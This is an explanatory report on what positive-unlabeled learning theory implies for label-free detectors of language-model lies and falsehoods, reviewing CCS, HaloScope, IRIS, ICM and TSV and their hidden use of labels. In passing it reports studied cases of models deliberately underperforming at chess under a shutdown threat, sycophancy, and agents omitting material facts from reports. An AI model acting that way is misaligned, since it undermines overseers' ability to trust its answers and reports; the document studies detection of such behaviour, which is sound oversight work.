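# What positive-unlabeled learning theory implies for label-free lie and falsehood detection

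## Lies, falsehoods and learning from one labelled class

Lie detection for language models is the attempt to tell, from a model's text or the numbers it computes internally, when the model asserts something it takes to be untrue. Most detectors are classifiers, programs that sort examples into two classes, and a classifier ordinarily learns from labelled examples. Labelled examples of lies are scarce, and their labels are often doubtful, so researchers have built "label-free" detectors, which learn from unlabelled outputs. Positive-unlabeled (PU) learning is the branch of statistics that studies a similar problem, in which the learner has only some labelled examples of one class and a large unlabelled mixture of both. Its theorems set limits on what can be learned from such data, however much of it there is.

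Statisticians and computer scientists developed the theory for medical records, advertising clicks and protein databases. Its implications for lie detectors are mostly deductions, and each is reliable only to the extent that a theorem's assumptions fit a real language model.

Suppose a company runs a chat model and keeps 10,000 of its answers, 200 of which are lies. (The figures are invented for the arithmetic.) Nobody at the company knows how many of the answers are lies, and nobody can mark which ones are.

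### Falsehoods, lies and hallucinations

A fact-checker with enough time could mark every false answer in the collection. These answers are falsehoods, meaning they are false whatever the model believes. They would include some of the 200 lies and many honest mistakes.

A lie is a statement that contradicts what the model itself takes to be true. The usual way to establish what a model takes to be true comes from Liars' Bench, a collection of test data for lie detectors. According to EleutherAI, a research group that entered a lie-detection contest in July 2026, the tester asks the model a question several times without any pressure to lie. If the answers agree, they count as the model's belief, and a later response that contradicts them counts as a lie. "Belief" here means a steady pattern of answers and implies nothing about an inner life. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues,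 2025) uses a similar method. It asks about each proposition three times without pressure, adds two indirect yes-or-no questions, and records "no belief" if the model lacks the knowledge or its replies conflict. Under this scheme, a model cannot lie about a matter on which it has no belief.

The Liars' Bench test does not require an intention to deceive. The traditional definition, given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008), does require it: a liar states something they believe to be false and intends the listener to believe it. Ren and colleagues also include intention in their definition, but they build it into their scenarios rather than checking each answer for it. The belief-relative notion of lying is also wider than strategic deception, in which a system tries to create a false belief to achieve some further end. It is narrower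 in that it excludes misleading by omission. *AgentDecept* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) counts such concealment as deception when an agent, a model that carries out tasks with software tools, omits a material fact from a report that ought to contain it. The agent can do this without making a false statement, so a detector of lies in the strict sense has nothing to score.

Hallucination is the most loosely used of the three terms. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, use it for plausible falsehoods that a model produces by guessing. They asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew, and got three different wrong dates. Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, want to reserve the word for confident incorrectness, which excludes a wrong answer that the model flags as a guess.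 They audited papers with "hallucination" in the title from five major conferences and found that only 35% defined it as a confident or plausible error. *Can LLMs Lie?* (2025) uses the term even more broadly, setting the probability of hallucination on simple factual questions equal to one minus the probability of a true answer.

If hallucination means a falsehood that the model states confidently and in error, the three terms pick out different sets of answers:

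| Output | Falsehood | Lie | Hallucination |
|---|---|---|---|
| An invented birthday, stated as fact | yes | no | yes |
| A wrong date, offered as a guess | yes | no | no |
| A chess move the model gives as its best under threat of deletion, when it finds the winning move without the threat | yes | yes | no |
| A yes-or-no answer, given under pressure, that contradicts the model's own mistaken belief | no | yes | no |

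The chess case comes from *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize* (Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues, 2026). Their model found the checkmating move when the prompt described it as a strong player. When the prompt threatened it with shutdown and deletion if its rating passed 1200, the model picked a different move and stood by that choice.

The last row covers lies that turn out to be true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates it with Sartre's story *The Wall*, in which a prisoner tries to mislead his interrogators about a comrade's hiding place and happens to name the right one. Such lies are ordinary for language models, because on a yes-or-no question any lie that contradicts a false belief is true, and models hold many false beliefs. Ren and colleagues report that even highly capable models tend to score only somewhat above 70% on their neutral belief questions. *Probing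 the Geometry of Truth* (2025) would not count a true statement as a lie, because it follows an older convention on which a speaker lies only when it knows the correct answer, so lies are a subset of untruths. The belief-relative definition does count true statements as lies when the speaker believes them false and means to deceive, and even a perfect detector of falsehoods will miss them.

Some measurements support the claim that lies and falsehoods are different classes. Across 27 models, Ren and colleagues found that accuracy rose with training compute (a rank correlation of 0.87) while honesty under pressure fell (−0.60). A falsehood detector and a lie detector would therefore rank those models quite differently.

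Lies are therefore harder to label than falsehoods, and the extra labour is only part of the difficulty. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) point out in *Did You Lie?* that the task is circular, because proving that a statement is a lie requires showing that the model holds the contrary belief, which is already a form of lie detection. The neutral-question method avoids this by assuming that the model's belief stays the same when the context changes, which may not be true. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) told Google's model Gemini in its instructions that it was a different model, Qwen, and found it very hard to convince Gemini otherwise. They think it better to say that the prompt changed Gemini's belief about itself than that Gemini lied.

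Ordinary inconsistency can also look like lying, since in both cases the model is right in one context and wrong in another. Kim and colleagues call an error a "semantic illusion" if it disappears when someone rewords the question. Hopkins and colleagues had this problem when labelling sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user. A hint of the user's opinion sometimes changed the answer at random, and their first labelling rule counted those changes as sycophantic. When they had a stronger model review the candidate lies, about a quarter of the labels changed.

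### What a detector reads, and how to score it

A language model processes text by computing long lists of numbers, called activations, at every layer for each word-piece. A probe is a small classifier that takes activations as input and returns a score, often a weighted sum of the numbers. Zhang and colleagues, for example, replayed agents' transcripts through GLM-4.7-Flash, used the activations at one layer to score each word-piece the assistant had written, and took the highest score as the score for the whole transcript. Other detectors use only the text, or ask the model follow-up questions.

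Whatever it reads, a detector usually ends in a score, and someone has to choose a threshold above which an answer raises a flag. Recall is the share of lies that the detector flags. The false-positive rate is the share of honest statements that it flags. Precision is the share of flagged answers that really are lies, and it depends on something outside the detector. Suppose a detector has 80% recall and a 5% false-positive rate. On the company's 10,000 answers it flags 160 of the 200 lies and 490 of the 9,800 honest answers, so its precision is 160 out of 650, about 25%. On a test set in which a fifth of the answers are lies, the same detector would reach 80%. Nothing about it has changed except the share of lies in the data, which statisticians call the class prior and write as π. In general

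$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi r}{\pi r + (1-\pi) q},$$

with *r* for recall and *q* for the false-positive rate. A company that does not know π cannot work out the precision of its detector, even if it knows the other two figures exactly.

AUROC does not depend on a threshold. It is the probability that the detector scores a randomly chosen lie above a randomly chosen honest statement, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect ranking. Hopkins and colleagues report it because accuracy also depends on whether the threshold is sensible. However, a detector with a high AUROC can still make mediocre decisions. In the July 2026 contest, one baseline, a small trusted model that read and judged each conversation, averaged an AUROC of 0.961 on one of the two validation sets. Its balanced accuracy, the average of recall and the share of honest statements left unflagged, was only 0.821 on the same data.

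### The mixture

PU learning starts from a simple description of an unmarked collection. Let *x* stand for whatever the detector sees of an answer, such as its activations. Lies have some distribution over the possible values of *x*, written p₊, and honest statements have another, p₋. The collection as a whole then follows

$$p(x) = \pi\, p_+(x) + (1-\pi)\, p_-(x).$$

This is true by definition of any collection with two classes, but the company observes only the left-hand side. One crude feature, for example, is whether an answer contains a flat denial. If 60% of lies and 10% of honest answers contain one, then 0.02 × 60% + 0.98 × 10% = 11% of the collection does, and the company can see only the 11% figure.

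If the company also has a separate set of known lies, it can learn that 60% of lies contain a denial, but it still doesn't know the share of lies in the collection or the rate of denials among honest answers. The data fit a collection with no lies and an honest denial rate of 11%. They also fit one in which 18% of the answers are lies and no honest answer contains a denial. Richer features can lower the upper end of that range, but they cannot raise the lower end above zero without a further assumption. The usual one is irreducibility, which requires that the distribution of honest answers not be a mixture that includes the lie distribution. Most earlier PU work avoids this problem by taking π, here the share of lies, as known in advance, as Mansouri and Ben-David (2025) note in *Learning from positive and unlabeled examples*. For a deployed model's lies, π is plainly not known.

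The known lies can reach the company in two ways, and the arithmetic differs. In the one-sample setting (Bekker and Davis, in the survey *Learning From Positive and Unlabeled Data* (2020), call it the single-training-set scenario) the labels come from the collection itself. An auditor investigates the 10,000 answers and manages to confirm 50 of the 200 lies. The label frequency *c*, the share of all lies that carry a label, is then 25%. What remains is a collection of 9,950 answers with 150 lies in it, so the share of lies among the unlabelled answers has dropped from 2% to about 1.5%. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Accessible, Realistic, and Fair Evaluation of Positive-Unlabeled Learning Algorithms*, give the general formula for the leftover share:

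$$\bar\pi = \frac{(1-c)\,\pi}{1-c\,\pi}.$$

In the two-sample, or case-control, setting, the labelled lies come from a separate source, so the collection keeps its original 2% of lies. Wang and colleagues found that algorithms designed for this setting lose a good deal of accuracy on one-sample data unless someone corrects for the shift.

Elkan and Noto (2008), in *Learning Classifiers from Only Positive and Unlabeled Data*, observe that one sample carries strictly more information than two, because it shows what fraction of all answers were labelled. For the company, that fraction is 50 in 10,000, or 0.5%. It equals π times *c*, but does not by itself determine either factor. A 2% share of lies with a quarter labelled gives 0.5%, and so does a 5% share with a tenth labelled.

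Research on lie detection nearly always uses two labelled samples, one honest and one deceptive. Because it is very hard to confirm lies among a deployed model's outputs, researchers produce them on purpose. Hopkins and colleagues used 12 settings designed to provoke lies and gathered about 200,000 labelled examples, honest and deceptive, from eight model families. This method supplies enough lies to study, but they may not resemble the lies a model tells in deployment.

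PU theory has names for the good case and the bad one. Call the chance that a given lie receives a label its propensity. Labels are selected completely at random, or SCAR, when every lie has the same propensity, so that the labelled lies are a fair sample of all lies. Elkan and Noto stated the condition formally, and most PU methods rest on it because it reduces the problem to ordinary classification with a correction. Labels are selected at random, or SAR, when the propensity depends on the features of the lie. (The names are unfortunate, since under SAR the selection can be heavily biased.) Bekker and Davis write the consequence as

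$$p_{\text{labelled}}(x) = \frac{e(x)}{c}\, p_+(x),$$

where *e*(*x*) is the propensity and *c* is its average over all lies. Suppose half of the company's 200 lies are blatant and half are subtle, and the auditor confirms 40% of the blatant ones but only 10% of the subtle ones. That again yields 50 labelled lies, but 40 of them are blatant. A detector that trusts the sample will take lies to be four-fifths blatant when the true figure is half.

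SAR is the more natural assumption for lies. In *Beyond the Selected Completely At Random Assumption*, Bekker, Robberechts and Davis (2018) note that labelled examples are often those that were easier to obtain or more obviously positive, and lies are probably no exception. Laboratory lies may not satisfy even SAR, which assumes that the labelled examples come from the same population as the other positives. Mansouri and Ben-David consider a looser case in which the labelled examples can come from any distribution, and their guarantees depend on how similar that distribution is to the real one.

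### How much labelling "label-free" allows

The company could be in one of four situations, ordered here from least to most labelling. In the first, it has only its 10,000 unlabelled answers. In the second, it also has some labelled examples of a single class, which is the PU setting. In the third, it has a small number of labelled examples of both classes alongside the unlabelled answers, which statisticians call semi-supervised learning. In the fourth, every answer is labelled.

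People who write about lie detection use "label-free" loosely for any of the lower three steps of the scale. This matters because a few labels can make a large difference without being mentioned. The same problem occurs in PU research, where Wang and colleagues found that many published algorithms tune their settings, or decide when to stop training, on a validation set that includes marked negatives, even though PU learning is defined by having none. A detector that learns from unmarked answers and then has its threshold set on 100 marked ones belongs on the third step. Knowledge can also take forms other than labels. Someone who writes down both the "yes" and the "no" answer to a question knows that exactly one of them is true, without knowing which, and that is more than the bottom step provides.

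The labelled class can be either the lies or the honest statements, and the mathematics is the same in both cases. This report treats lies as the positive class unless otherwise noted. If the company has known honest statements instead of known lies, the labelled class makes up 98% of the collection and the lies have no labelled examples. For falsehoods, the labelled class can likewise be the true statements. Bekker and Davis give knowledge bases as a standard source of PU data, because a knowledge base typically stores true statements and leaves the truth of everything else open.

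Honest examples are also much easier to collect. Under the belief-relative definition, the model's steady answers to neutral questions count as honest, so the company can collect as many as it likes. A labelled lie requires a neutral answer, a pressured answer and a judgement that the two conflict. But answers to neutral questions don't represent the honest statements in the company's files well, because the model made many of those statements under pressure. A detector that learns to separate neutral answers from the rest of the files could end up detecting pressure instead of lies. Hopkins and colleagues suspect something similar of their own detectors, which in some settings may have learned to recognise a change of context instead of lying.

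## How label-free detectors work and the labels they still use

Training a detector on unlabeled answers requires replacing the labels with an assumption about how true and false answers differ. The assumption may be that true and false answers come in matched pairs, that false answers are rare and far from the rest, or that the model is less sure of false answers. Each of the main detectors turns one such assumption into a training procedure. Most of their designers set out to detect falsehoods, so using these detectors on lies requires further reasoning.

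### Contrast pairs

The best-known label-free detector is contrast-consistent search (CCS), which Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*. They take yes-or-no questions with clear answers and write each one twice, once followed by "Yes" and once by "No". For "Are cats mammals?", the "Yes" version is true and the "No" version is false. They run both versions through the model and keep the activations at the last token, written φ(x⁺) for "Yes" and φ(x⁻) for "No".

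The two versions differ in their last word and in their truth. The last word is useless for the purpose and very easy to find, so CCS first removes it. It subtracts the average "Yes" activation from every "Yes" activation, and does the same for "No":

$$\tilde\phi(x_i^+) = \phi(x_i^+) - \mu^+, \qquad \tilde\phi(x_i^-) = \phi(x_i^-) - \mu^-.$$

The two groups now have the same average, and a probe can no longer separate them by their position. The probe itself is a weighted sum squeezed into the range from 0 to 1, which serves as the probability *p* that a statement is true. Training looks for the weights that minimise, on average over the pairs,

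$$\left[p(x_i^+) - \left(1 - p(x_i^-)\right)\right]^2 + \min\{p(x_i^+),\, p(x_i^-)\}^2.$$

The first term, the consistency loss, penalises a pair whose two probabilities don't add up to one. A probe that returned 0.5 for everything would have zero consistency loss, so the second term, the confidence loss, penalises a pair in which neither probability is near zero. Both terms are needed, because a probe that returned 0 for everything would have zero confidence loss. A pair scored 0.9 and 0.2 has a total loss of 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, while a pair scored 0.5 and 0.5 has a total loss of 0.25. For a new question, the probe's answer is "Yes" if the average of *p*(x⁺) and 1 − *p*(x⁻) exceeds 0.5.

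A major advantage of CCS is that the class prior of its mixture is known, because the pairs are written so that exactly half of the statements are true. The risky assumption is about which feature dominates. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) points out that normalisation removes the most salient difference within the pairs, and that CCS then implicitly treats the next most salient one as knowledge. The loss is not defined in terms of truth, and proofs show that other features can fit it just as well.

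Burns and colleagues also tried a simpler method, contrast-pair PCA. For each question, they subtracted the normalised "No" activation from the normalised "Yes" activation. They then found the first principal component of these differences, the direction along which the differences vary most, and classified each question by which side of zero its projection fell on. This assumes that truth is the largest source of variation left in the differences. Averaged over five models and ten datasets, the method reached 70.1% accuracy, against 71.2% for CCS, 67.2% for the models' own calibrated answers and 83.7% for a probe trained on labels. Since contrast-pair PCA comes so close to CCS, most of CCS's accuracy probably comes from the pairing and normalisation, and only a little from its loss.

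To catch lies with either method, one would compare the probe's answer with the model's and flag disagreements. Burns and colleagues did not test this, because they knew of no suitable test of lying at the time. In their closest experiment, they put a string of absurdly wrong answers before the question. The accuracy of one model, UnifiedQA, fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the accuracy of CCS on the same model went from 82.1% to 83.8%. However, a prefix of correct answers had much the same effect, so the model's accuracy may have fallen because the prompt was odd rather than because the model imitated false text. CCS also stayed accurate only when the probe used the part of UnifiedQA that processes the question. On the part that generates the answer, its accuracy fell from 81.0% to 73.5%.

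### Distance from the centre

*HaloScope* (Du, Xiao and Li, 2024) works directly with the single answers a deployed model gives, without an opposite answer written for each question. It describes the collection of answers by the same mixture formula as PU learning, with π as the share of "hallucinated" answers. In its experiments, an answer counts as hallucinated if it does not resemble the reference answer closely enough, so the positive class is falsehoods.

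The method takes the activation at the last word-piece of each question and answer, and subtracts the average over the whole collection so that the centre lies at zero. A singular value decomposition then finds the directions along which the centred points spread furthest. Each answer receives the score

$$\zeta_i = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} \sigma_j \,\langle f_i, v_j\rangle^2,$$

where *f*ᵢ is the centred activation, *v*ⱼ is the *j*-th direction, σⱼ measures the spread along it and *k* is the number of directions kept. Answers that score above a threshold *T* form a provisional "false" set, and the others form a provisional "true" set. A small neural network learns to tell the two sets apart, and this network, not the score, judges new answers. On Du and colleagues' main model it did better than the raw score on all four datasets they tried.

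Because of the squaring, only the distance from the centre counts, and HaloScope treats answers far from it as false. Du and colleagues justify this by assuming that most answers are true and that false ones are anomalous. A simple calculation (not theirs) shows why the share of false answers, π, matters. Suppose the true answers form one tight cluster and the false answers another, a distance *D* apart. The centre lies π*D* from the true cluster and (1 − π)*D* from the false one. If a tenth of the answers are false, they lie nine times as far from the centre as the true ones. If half are false, the score cannot separate the clusters, and if most are false, the true answers get the higher scores.

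Falsehoods can also be too rare. The gap between the clusters adds π(1 − π)*D*² to the variance along the line that joins them, which is 0.21*D*² when 30% of answers are false but only about 0.02*D*² when 2% are. At 2%, some other difference between answers, such as their topic or length, is much more likely to produce the largest spread, and the top directions will then describe that difference. Keeping several directions helps, as long as the right one is among them. Real activations are messier than two tight clusters, but HaloScope still needs falsehoods to be rare enough to stand apart and common enough to shape the directions it finds. The company with 200 lies among its 10,000 answers would have trouble meeting the second requirement. Its lies would also be mixed with a larger number of honest mistakes, and no step of the procedure distinguishes the two.

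### Confidence and coherence

Another way to get labels is to take them from the model. *Unsupervised Hallucination Detection by Inspecting Reasoning Processes* (Srey, Wu and Luu, 2025) does this with a method called IRIS. IRIS prompts a language model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct in the main experiments, to check a statement step by step and then give a probability that it is correct. This probability becomes a soft label, a number between 0 and 1 instead of "true" or "false". The probe learns to predict the soft label from the activation at the end of the model's verification, not from the activation for the statement itself. Because some of these labels are wrong, each training target blends the stated probability with the probe's current prediction, and an extra loss term discourages overconfidence on doubtful targets.

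IRIS assumes that the model's uncertainty tracks falsehood. It assumes nothing about how rare falsehoods are or which direction dominates. The assumption fails for misconceptions that the model holds confidently, which get a label near "true", so the probe learns to classify them as true. This is less of a defect for lie detection, which depends on what the model believes. If the same model makes and checks a statement, and checks it honestly, its confidence is close to the quantity a lie detector needs. Srey and colleagues used one model to check statements from people and from other models, so their figures measure falsehood detection rather than lie detection.

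On a dataset of short factual statements, IRIS was right 90.4% of the time, compared with 63.2% for CCS and 91.3% for the same kind of probe trained on correct labels. But the model reached 87.5% when Srey and colleagues told it to reason and then answer, so the probe improved on asking the model directly by only about three points. On machine-written continuations of Wikipedia articles, the probe raised accuracy more, from 62.1% to 68.4%, but a probe trained on correct labels reached 77.8%.

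Internal coherence maximization, or ICM, does not use activations at all. Wen, Ankner and colleagues, in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, search for a set of labels that make each other predictable. Take three sums, 5 + 5 = 10, 3 + 4 = 7 and 5 + 5 = 8. If the first two carry the label "True" and the third "False", a model that sees any two of the labelled sums can easily guess the label of the other. For a whole collection *D* of claims *x*ᵢ with labels *y*ᵢ, the method scores a labelling by

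$$U(D) = \alpha \sum_i \log P\left(y_i \mid x_i,\ D \setminus (x_i, y_i)\right) - I(D).$$

The sum measures how well the model predicts each label when all the others are in its prompt. *I*(*D*) counts violations of a consistency rule that a person wrote. For example, the rule might say that two solutions to the same maths problem cannot both be correct if their final answers differ. The constant α sets the balance between these two terms.

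There are too many possible labellings to try them all, so the search starts from a few random labels, typically eight, and adds or revises one label at a time. At each step, it picks a claim, gives it the label to which the model assigns the higher probability given the other labels, and fixes any contradictions. It keeps the change if *U* goes up. It sometimes keeps a change that lowers *U*, but less often as the search proceeds. The final labels are used to fine-tune the model or as examples in its prompt.

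ICM assumes that the concept is salient, meaning that the pretrained model already represents it and readily sorts claims by it. Wen and colleagues built a task to break this assumption, in which the better of two poems was always the one that mentioned the sun, and ICM did no better than guessing. ICM also has a trivial solution, giving every claim the same label. Without the consistency rule, the search nearly always ended there on comparisons of chatbot answers, but rarely on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. Having very few lies in the collection would probably make this outcome more likely. If the company labels all 10,000 answers "honest", the labels predict each other very well and 98% of them are right.

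On TruthfulQA, ICM matched training on correct labels with a 70-billion-parameter Llama model and fell moderately short with an 8-billion-parameter one. Wen and colleagues at first distrusted results so close to the supervised ones, so they reran the method on a copy of the data without the labels, and one of them replicated the findings with separate code. The task was to classify ready-made answers from the dataset, so success shows that the model can recognise truth but is weaker evidence about whether a detector could catch that model lying.

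### Where the labels come in

None of these procedures is quite free of supervision in its published form. Some of it consists of labels and some of knowledge that a person wrote into the set-up:

| Detector | What decides which group is "true" | Other labels or human knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| CCS and contrast-pair PCA | labels of the test set | pairs of opposite answers; datasets balanced by label |
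| HaloScope | assumption that false answers lie further out | 100 labelled answers to choose the layer, *k* and *T* |
| IRIS | the model's stated confidence | a prompt that tells the model to check for truth |
| ICM | the words "True" and "False" in the prompt | a consistency rule for each kind of task |
| Truthfulness Separator Vector | labelled examples of both classes | 100 further labelled answers for tuning |

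The clearest gap is in CCS, which can sort statements into two groups but cannot identify which group is true. Reversing the sign of every weight in the probe, along with its constant term, turns each probability *p* into 1 − *p*. The loss stays exactly the same as long as the probabilities in each pair add up to one. A principal component has the same ambiguity. Burns and colleagues tried both ways of naming the groups on each test set and reported the better accuracy. That choice takes only one bit of information from the labels, but the wrong choice would turn 71.2% accuracy into 28.8%. Reporting the better accuracy also slightly inflates the score of a useless probe, since random guesses on 400 test questions average about 52% under this rule.

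Burns and colleagues suggest a way to identify the false group without labels. If two statements land in different groups, one of them is false, so joining them with "and" produces a false statement. The group that the joined statement falls into is the false one. This works in principle, provided that the model and the probe can both handle compound statements.

HaloScope gets its orientation from the assumption about distance, but uses labels to tune almost everything else. Du and colleagues keep a quarter of TruthfulQA's 817 questions for testing and 100 for validation, which leaves about 513 unlabelled answers, or roughly five for every labelled validation answer. The 100 validation labels settle important choices, including which layer to use. Detection works best in the middle layers, and when Du and colleagues summed the scores of all the layers instead of picking one, AUROC fell from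 78.6% to 65.8%. Using a fixed middle layer might have lowered AUROC much less, but that would require knowing in advance which layer to fix.

They also compared activations from three places within a layer and used the best place for each model. For OPT-6.7b, the choice raised AUROC on TruthfulQA from 69.0 to 73.2. The best figures in that comparison are identical to those in the main results, which suggests that they used the test questions to make the choice.

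Reimplementations of a method can use more labels than the original. *OpenHalDet* (2026), a benchmark for hallucination detectors, includes a version of HaloScope that picks the number of directions by AUROC on labelled training answers. It uses the same labels to decide whether a large score should mean "false" or "true", so it no longer depends on the assumption that false answers get larger scores. This version may well be a better detector, but it should be classed as semi-supervised.

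A method can also fix the class prior without mentioning π. Srey and colleagues classified statements with two rival uncertainty scores by calling everything above the median false, which assumes that half of the statements are false. On one topic in their tests, IRIS and two fully supervised probes all scored exactly 93.22%. This would happen if all three put every statement into the larger class. If they did, about 93% of the statements belong to one class, and a median split cannot reach 60% accuracy, however well the score ranks the statements. The two rival scores got about 58%.

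### A detector that admits to using labels

*Steer LLM Latents for Hallucination Detection* (Park, Du and colleagues, 2025) makes its supervision explicit. Its Truthfulness Separator Vector (TSV) starts from 32 labelled answers on TruthfulQA and 64 on other datasets. These include both classes, so in PU learning terms the method is semi-supervised.

TSV changes the activations before it classifies them. After the model has produced an answer, the method feeds the text through the model again and adds one learned vector to the activations at a middle layer. The later layers carry the effect forward. At the final layer it takes the activation for the last word-piece, scales it to length one, and compares this *r* with two prototypes, μ for true answers and μ for false ones:

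$$p(c \mid r) = \frac{\exp(\kappa\, \mu_c^\top r)}{\sum_{c'} \exp(\kappa\, \mu_{c'}^\top r)}.$$

Here *c* is the class and κ controls how sharply the probability changes with the angle. Training adjusts the added vector so that the labelled answers cluster around the prototypes for their classes.

Next, TSV uses optimal transport to give the unlabelled answers provisional labels that fit the current probabilities as well as possible, subject to a fixed share for each class. It then adds the 128 answers with the most confident labels to the labelled set and trains again. On TruthfulQA, about 95% of those provisional labels were correct.

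The fixed share is an estimate of π, which Park and colleagues take from the labelled examples. They assume that labels are missing completely at random, so the labelled answers are a random sample of all answers, true and false. This assumption is stronger than SCAR, which concerns only the positives. Even when it holds, 32 examples give only a rough estimate. If 30% of all answers are false, the share of false answers among the 32 will typically be off by about eight percentage points.

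Most of the method's performance comes from the labelled examples, but only when it can use the vector to reshape the activations. With the vector and the 32 labelled examples, AUROC on TruthfulQA was 80.9, and adding the unlabelled answers raised it to 84.2. With the examples but no vector, it was 52.2, hardly better than chance. The method uses another 100 labels for validation.

### Results since 2024

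HaloScope's best-known result, reported by Du and colleagues in 2024, is an AUROC of 78.6 on TruthfulQA with answers from Meta's LLaMA-2-7b-chat. A classifier trained on full labels reached 81.0, and CCS reached 61.3. Part of CCS's shortfall came from training on human-written answers. When it was retrained on the model's own answers, it reached 68.0. The 2.4-point gap between HaloScope and the fully supervised classifier is less informative than it looks because the test had only about 204 questions. By a standard approximation, an AUROC near 79 on that many questions has a standard error of around three points.

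Park and colleagues repeated the comparison in 2025 on newer models. They included perplexity, which needs no training and measures how low a probability the model assigns to the wording of its own answer.

| AUROC on TruthfulQA | LLaMA-2-7b (Du and colleagues) | Llama-3.1-8B (Park and colleagues) | Qwen-2.5-7B (Park and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 56.8 | 71.4 | 65.1 |
| CCS | 61.3 | 66.4 | 67.9 |
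| HaloScope | 78.6 | 70.6 | 81.3 |
| Probe trained on full labels | 81.0 | 78.2 | 81.7 |
| TSV | – | 84.2 | 87.3 |

HaloScope nearly matches the supervised probe on Qwen, but on Llama-3.1 it scores almost eight points below the probe and slightly below perplexity. Park and colleagues conclude that unsupervised methods perform inconsistently across models and datasets. This inconsistency would be expected if the methods' assumptions about distance or variance hold for some collections and not others, but the experiments don't isolate the cause.

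The newest comparisons are harder to interpret because the reimplementations differ. *SpanUQ* (2026) reports that HaloScope averages an AUROC of 82.0 at finding the faulty passages within an answer, 11.1 points below *SpanUQ*'s own detector. HaloScope is at a disadvantage on this task because it gives each answer a single score, which all the answer's passages had to share. On the other hand, *SpanUQ* describes HaloScope as a reduction to principal components followed by logistic regression on about 17,000 training answers, which leaves out the provisional labels that made the original label-free.

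IRIS has performed fairly well. *HalluTracer* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested it on six models and found AUROCs between 65 and 74 on TruthfulQA. The paper's own supervised detector, which averages probes from every layer, scored between 71 and 81, but IRIS beat a simpler supervised probe on four of the six models.

All of these numbers depend on what counts as a false answer. Du and colleagues, and later Park and colleagues, label an answer true if its automatically measured similarity to the reference answer exceeds 0.5, so a correct answer in unusual words can be labelled false. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) criticises older measures that count shared words, and finds that another language model judges answers more faithfully. Guo and colleagues used such a judge for TruthfulQA.

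Even a better judge would only identify false answers, which are not necessarily lies. The TruthfulQA experiments did not pressure the model to lie, so most of the wrong answers in these comparisons are honest mistakes. A detector could therefore reach a high AUROC on them without being tested on any lies.

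## Why one unlabelled collection does not single out truth

Every detector described so far needs some assumption in place of labels. Even a very large collection of answers would not remove this need, for reasons that apply to any mixture of two classes.

### Two ambiguities

The mixture formula, *p* = π*p*₊ + (1 − π)*p*₋, is symmetric in its two classes. If we swap their names, so that 98% of the company's answers count as lies and 2% as honest, the same 10,000 answers fit the formula equally well. *Unsupervised Risk Estimation Using Only Conditional Independence Structure* (Steinhardt and Liang, 2016) gives the example of a classifier for handwritten 0s and 1s. If the definitions of the two digits are swapped after training, no one can detect the swap from unlabelled images. Knowing that the model lies less than half the time removes this ambiguity.

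The other ambiguity is far larger. As Aragam, Dan and colleagues (2018), in *Identifiability of Nonparametric Mixture Models and Bayes Optimal Clustering*, point out, any way of dividing up the possible answers gives a valid mixture. Take any set *A* of answers and split the collection into those inside it and those outside:

$$p(x) = P(A)\,p(x \mid A) + P(\text{not } A)\,p(x \mid \text{not } A).$$

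The company could let *A* be the answers that contain a flat denial, which would give a mixture with π = 11%. It could just as well choose the answers longer than 100 words, or the ones about chess. Even if it knew that exactly 200 of its answers were lies, it would have more than 10⁴⁰⁰ sets of 200 answers to choose from. Irreducibility, the usual condition for finding π when some lies are labelled, does not help here because every one of these splits satisfies it. When two groups have no answers in common, neither can be a mixture that includes the other.

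### The error of an arbitrary detector

A learner usually trains a classifier by minimising its error on the data, so it matters whether anyone can compute that error from unlabelled answers. Lu, Niu and colleagues (2018), in *On the Minimal Supervision for Training Any Binary Classifier from Only Unlabeled Data*, proved that one collection is not enough, at least for the standard way of doing it. Let *g*(*x*) be a detector's score, positive for "lie" and negative for "honest", and let ℓ be a loss, a penalty that is small when the score has the right sign. The risk is the average penalty,

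$$R(g) = \pi\,\mathbb{E}_+[\ell(g(x))] + (1-\pi)\,\mathbb{E}_-[\ell(-g(x))],$$

where 𝔼₊ averages over lies and 𝔼₋ over honest statements. The company cannot compute either average. It can only average over the whole collection, so Lu and colleagues looked for constants *a* and *b* such that

$$R(g) = \mathbb{E}\left[a\,\ell(g(x)) + b\,\ell(-g(x))\right]$$

for every possible detector *g*, with 𝔼 now averaging over the unlabelled answers. Their Theorem 2 is that no such constants exist, even if the learner knows π. The theorem assumes that the two classes do not overlap, so that a perfect detector exists, and that the loss either counts mistakes or is bounded in a similar way. The first condition describes what ought to be the easiest case.

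The proof needs only three detectors. One that flags everything is wrong about every honest answer, so its risk on the company's collection is 98%, which forces *b* to be 0.98. One that flags nothing is wrong about every lie, which forces *a* to be 0.02. The third is the perfect detector, which flags exactly the 200 lies and has a risk of zero. The formula gives it

$$0.02 \times 0.98 + 0.98 \times 0.02 = 3.92\%.$$

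This figure is correct for a detector that flags 200 answers at random, which would on average miss 196 lies and raise 196 false alarms. When the loss counts mistakes, the rewritten average depends only on how many answers a detector flags, so it cannot distinguish a perfect detector from one that flags the same number at random. On a balanced collection, it is 50% for every detector.

The theorem covers only corrections of this particular form, but the partitions above imply that no calculation on the unlabelled collection alone can determine a detector's error, even when the number of lies is known. Suppose the company knows that 200 answers are lies and has a detector that flags 200. If the detector flags exactly the lies, its error is zero, and if it flags none of the lies, its error is 4%. The collection is the same in both cases. Although the error is at most 4%, recall could be anywhere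 from 0 to 100%.

Lu and colleagues note that validation has the same problem. Someone who trains a detector by another method still cannot use the unlabelled answers to measure its error and adjust its settings. HaloScope's 100 labelled answers therefore look hard to replace.

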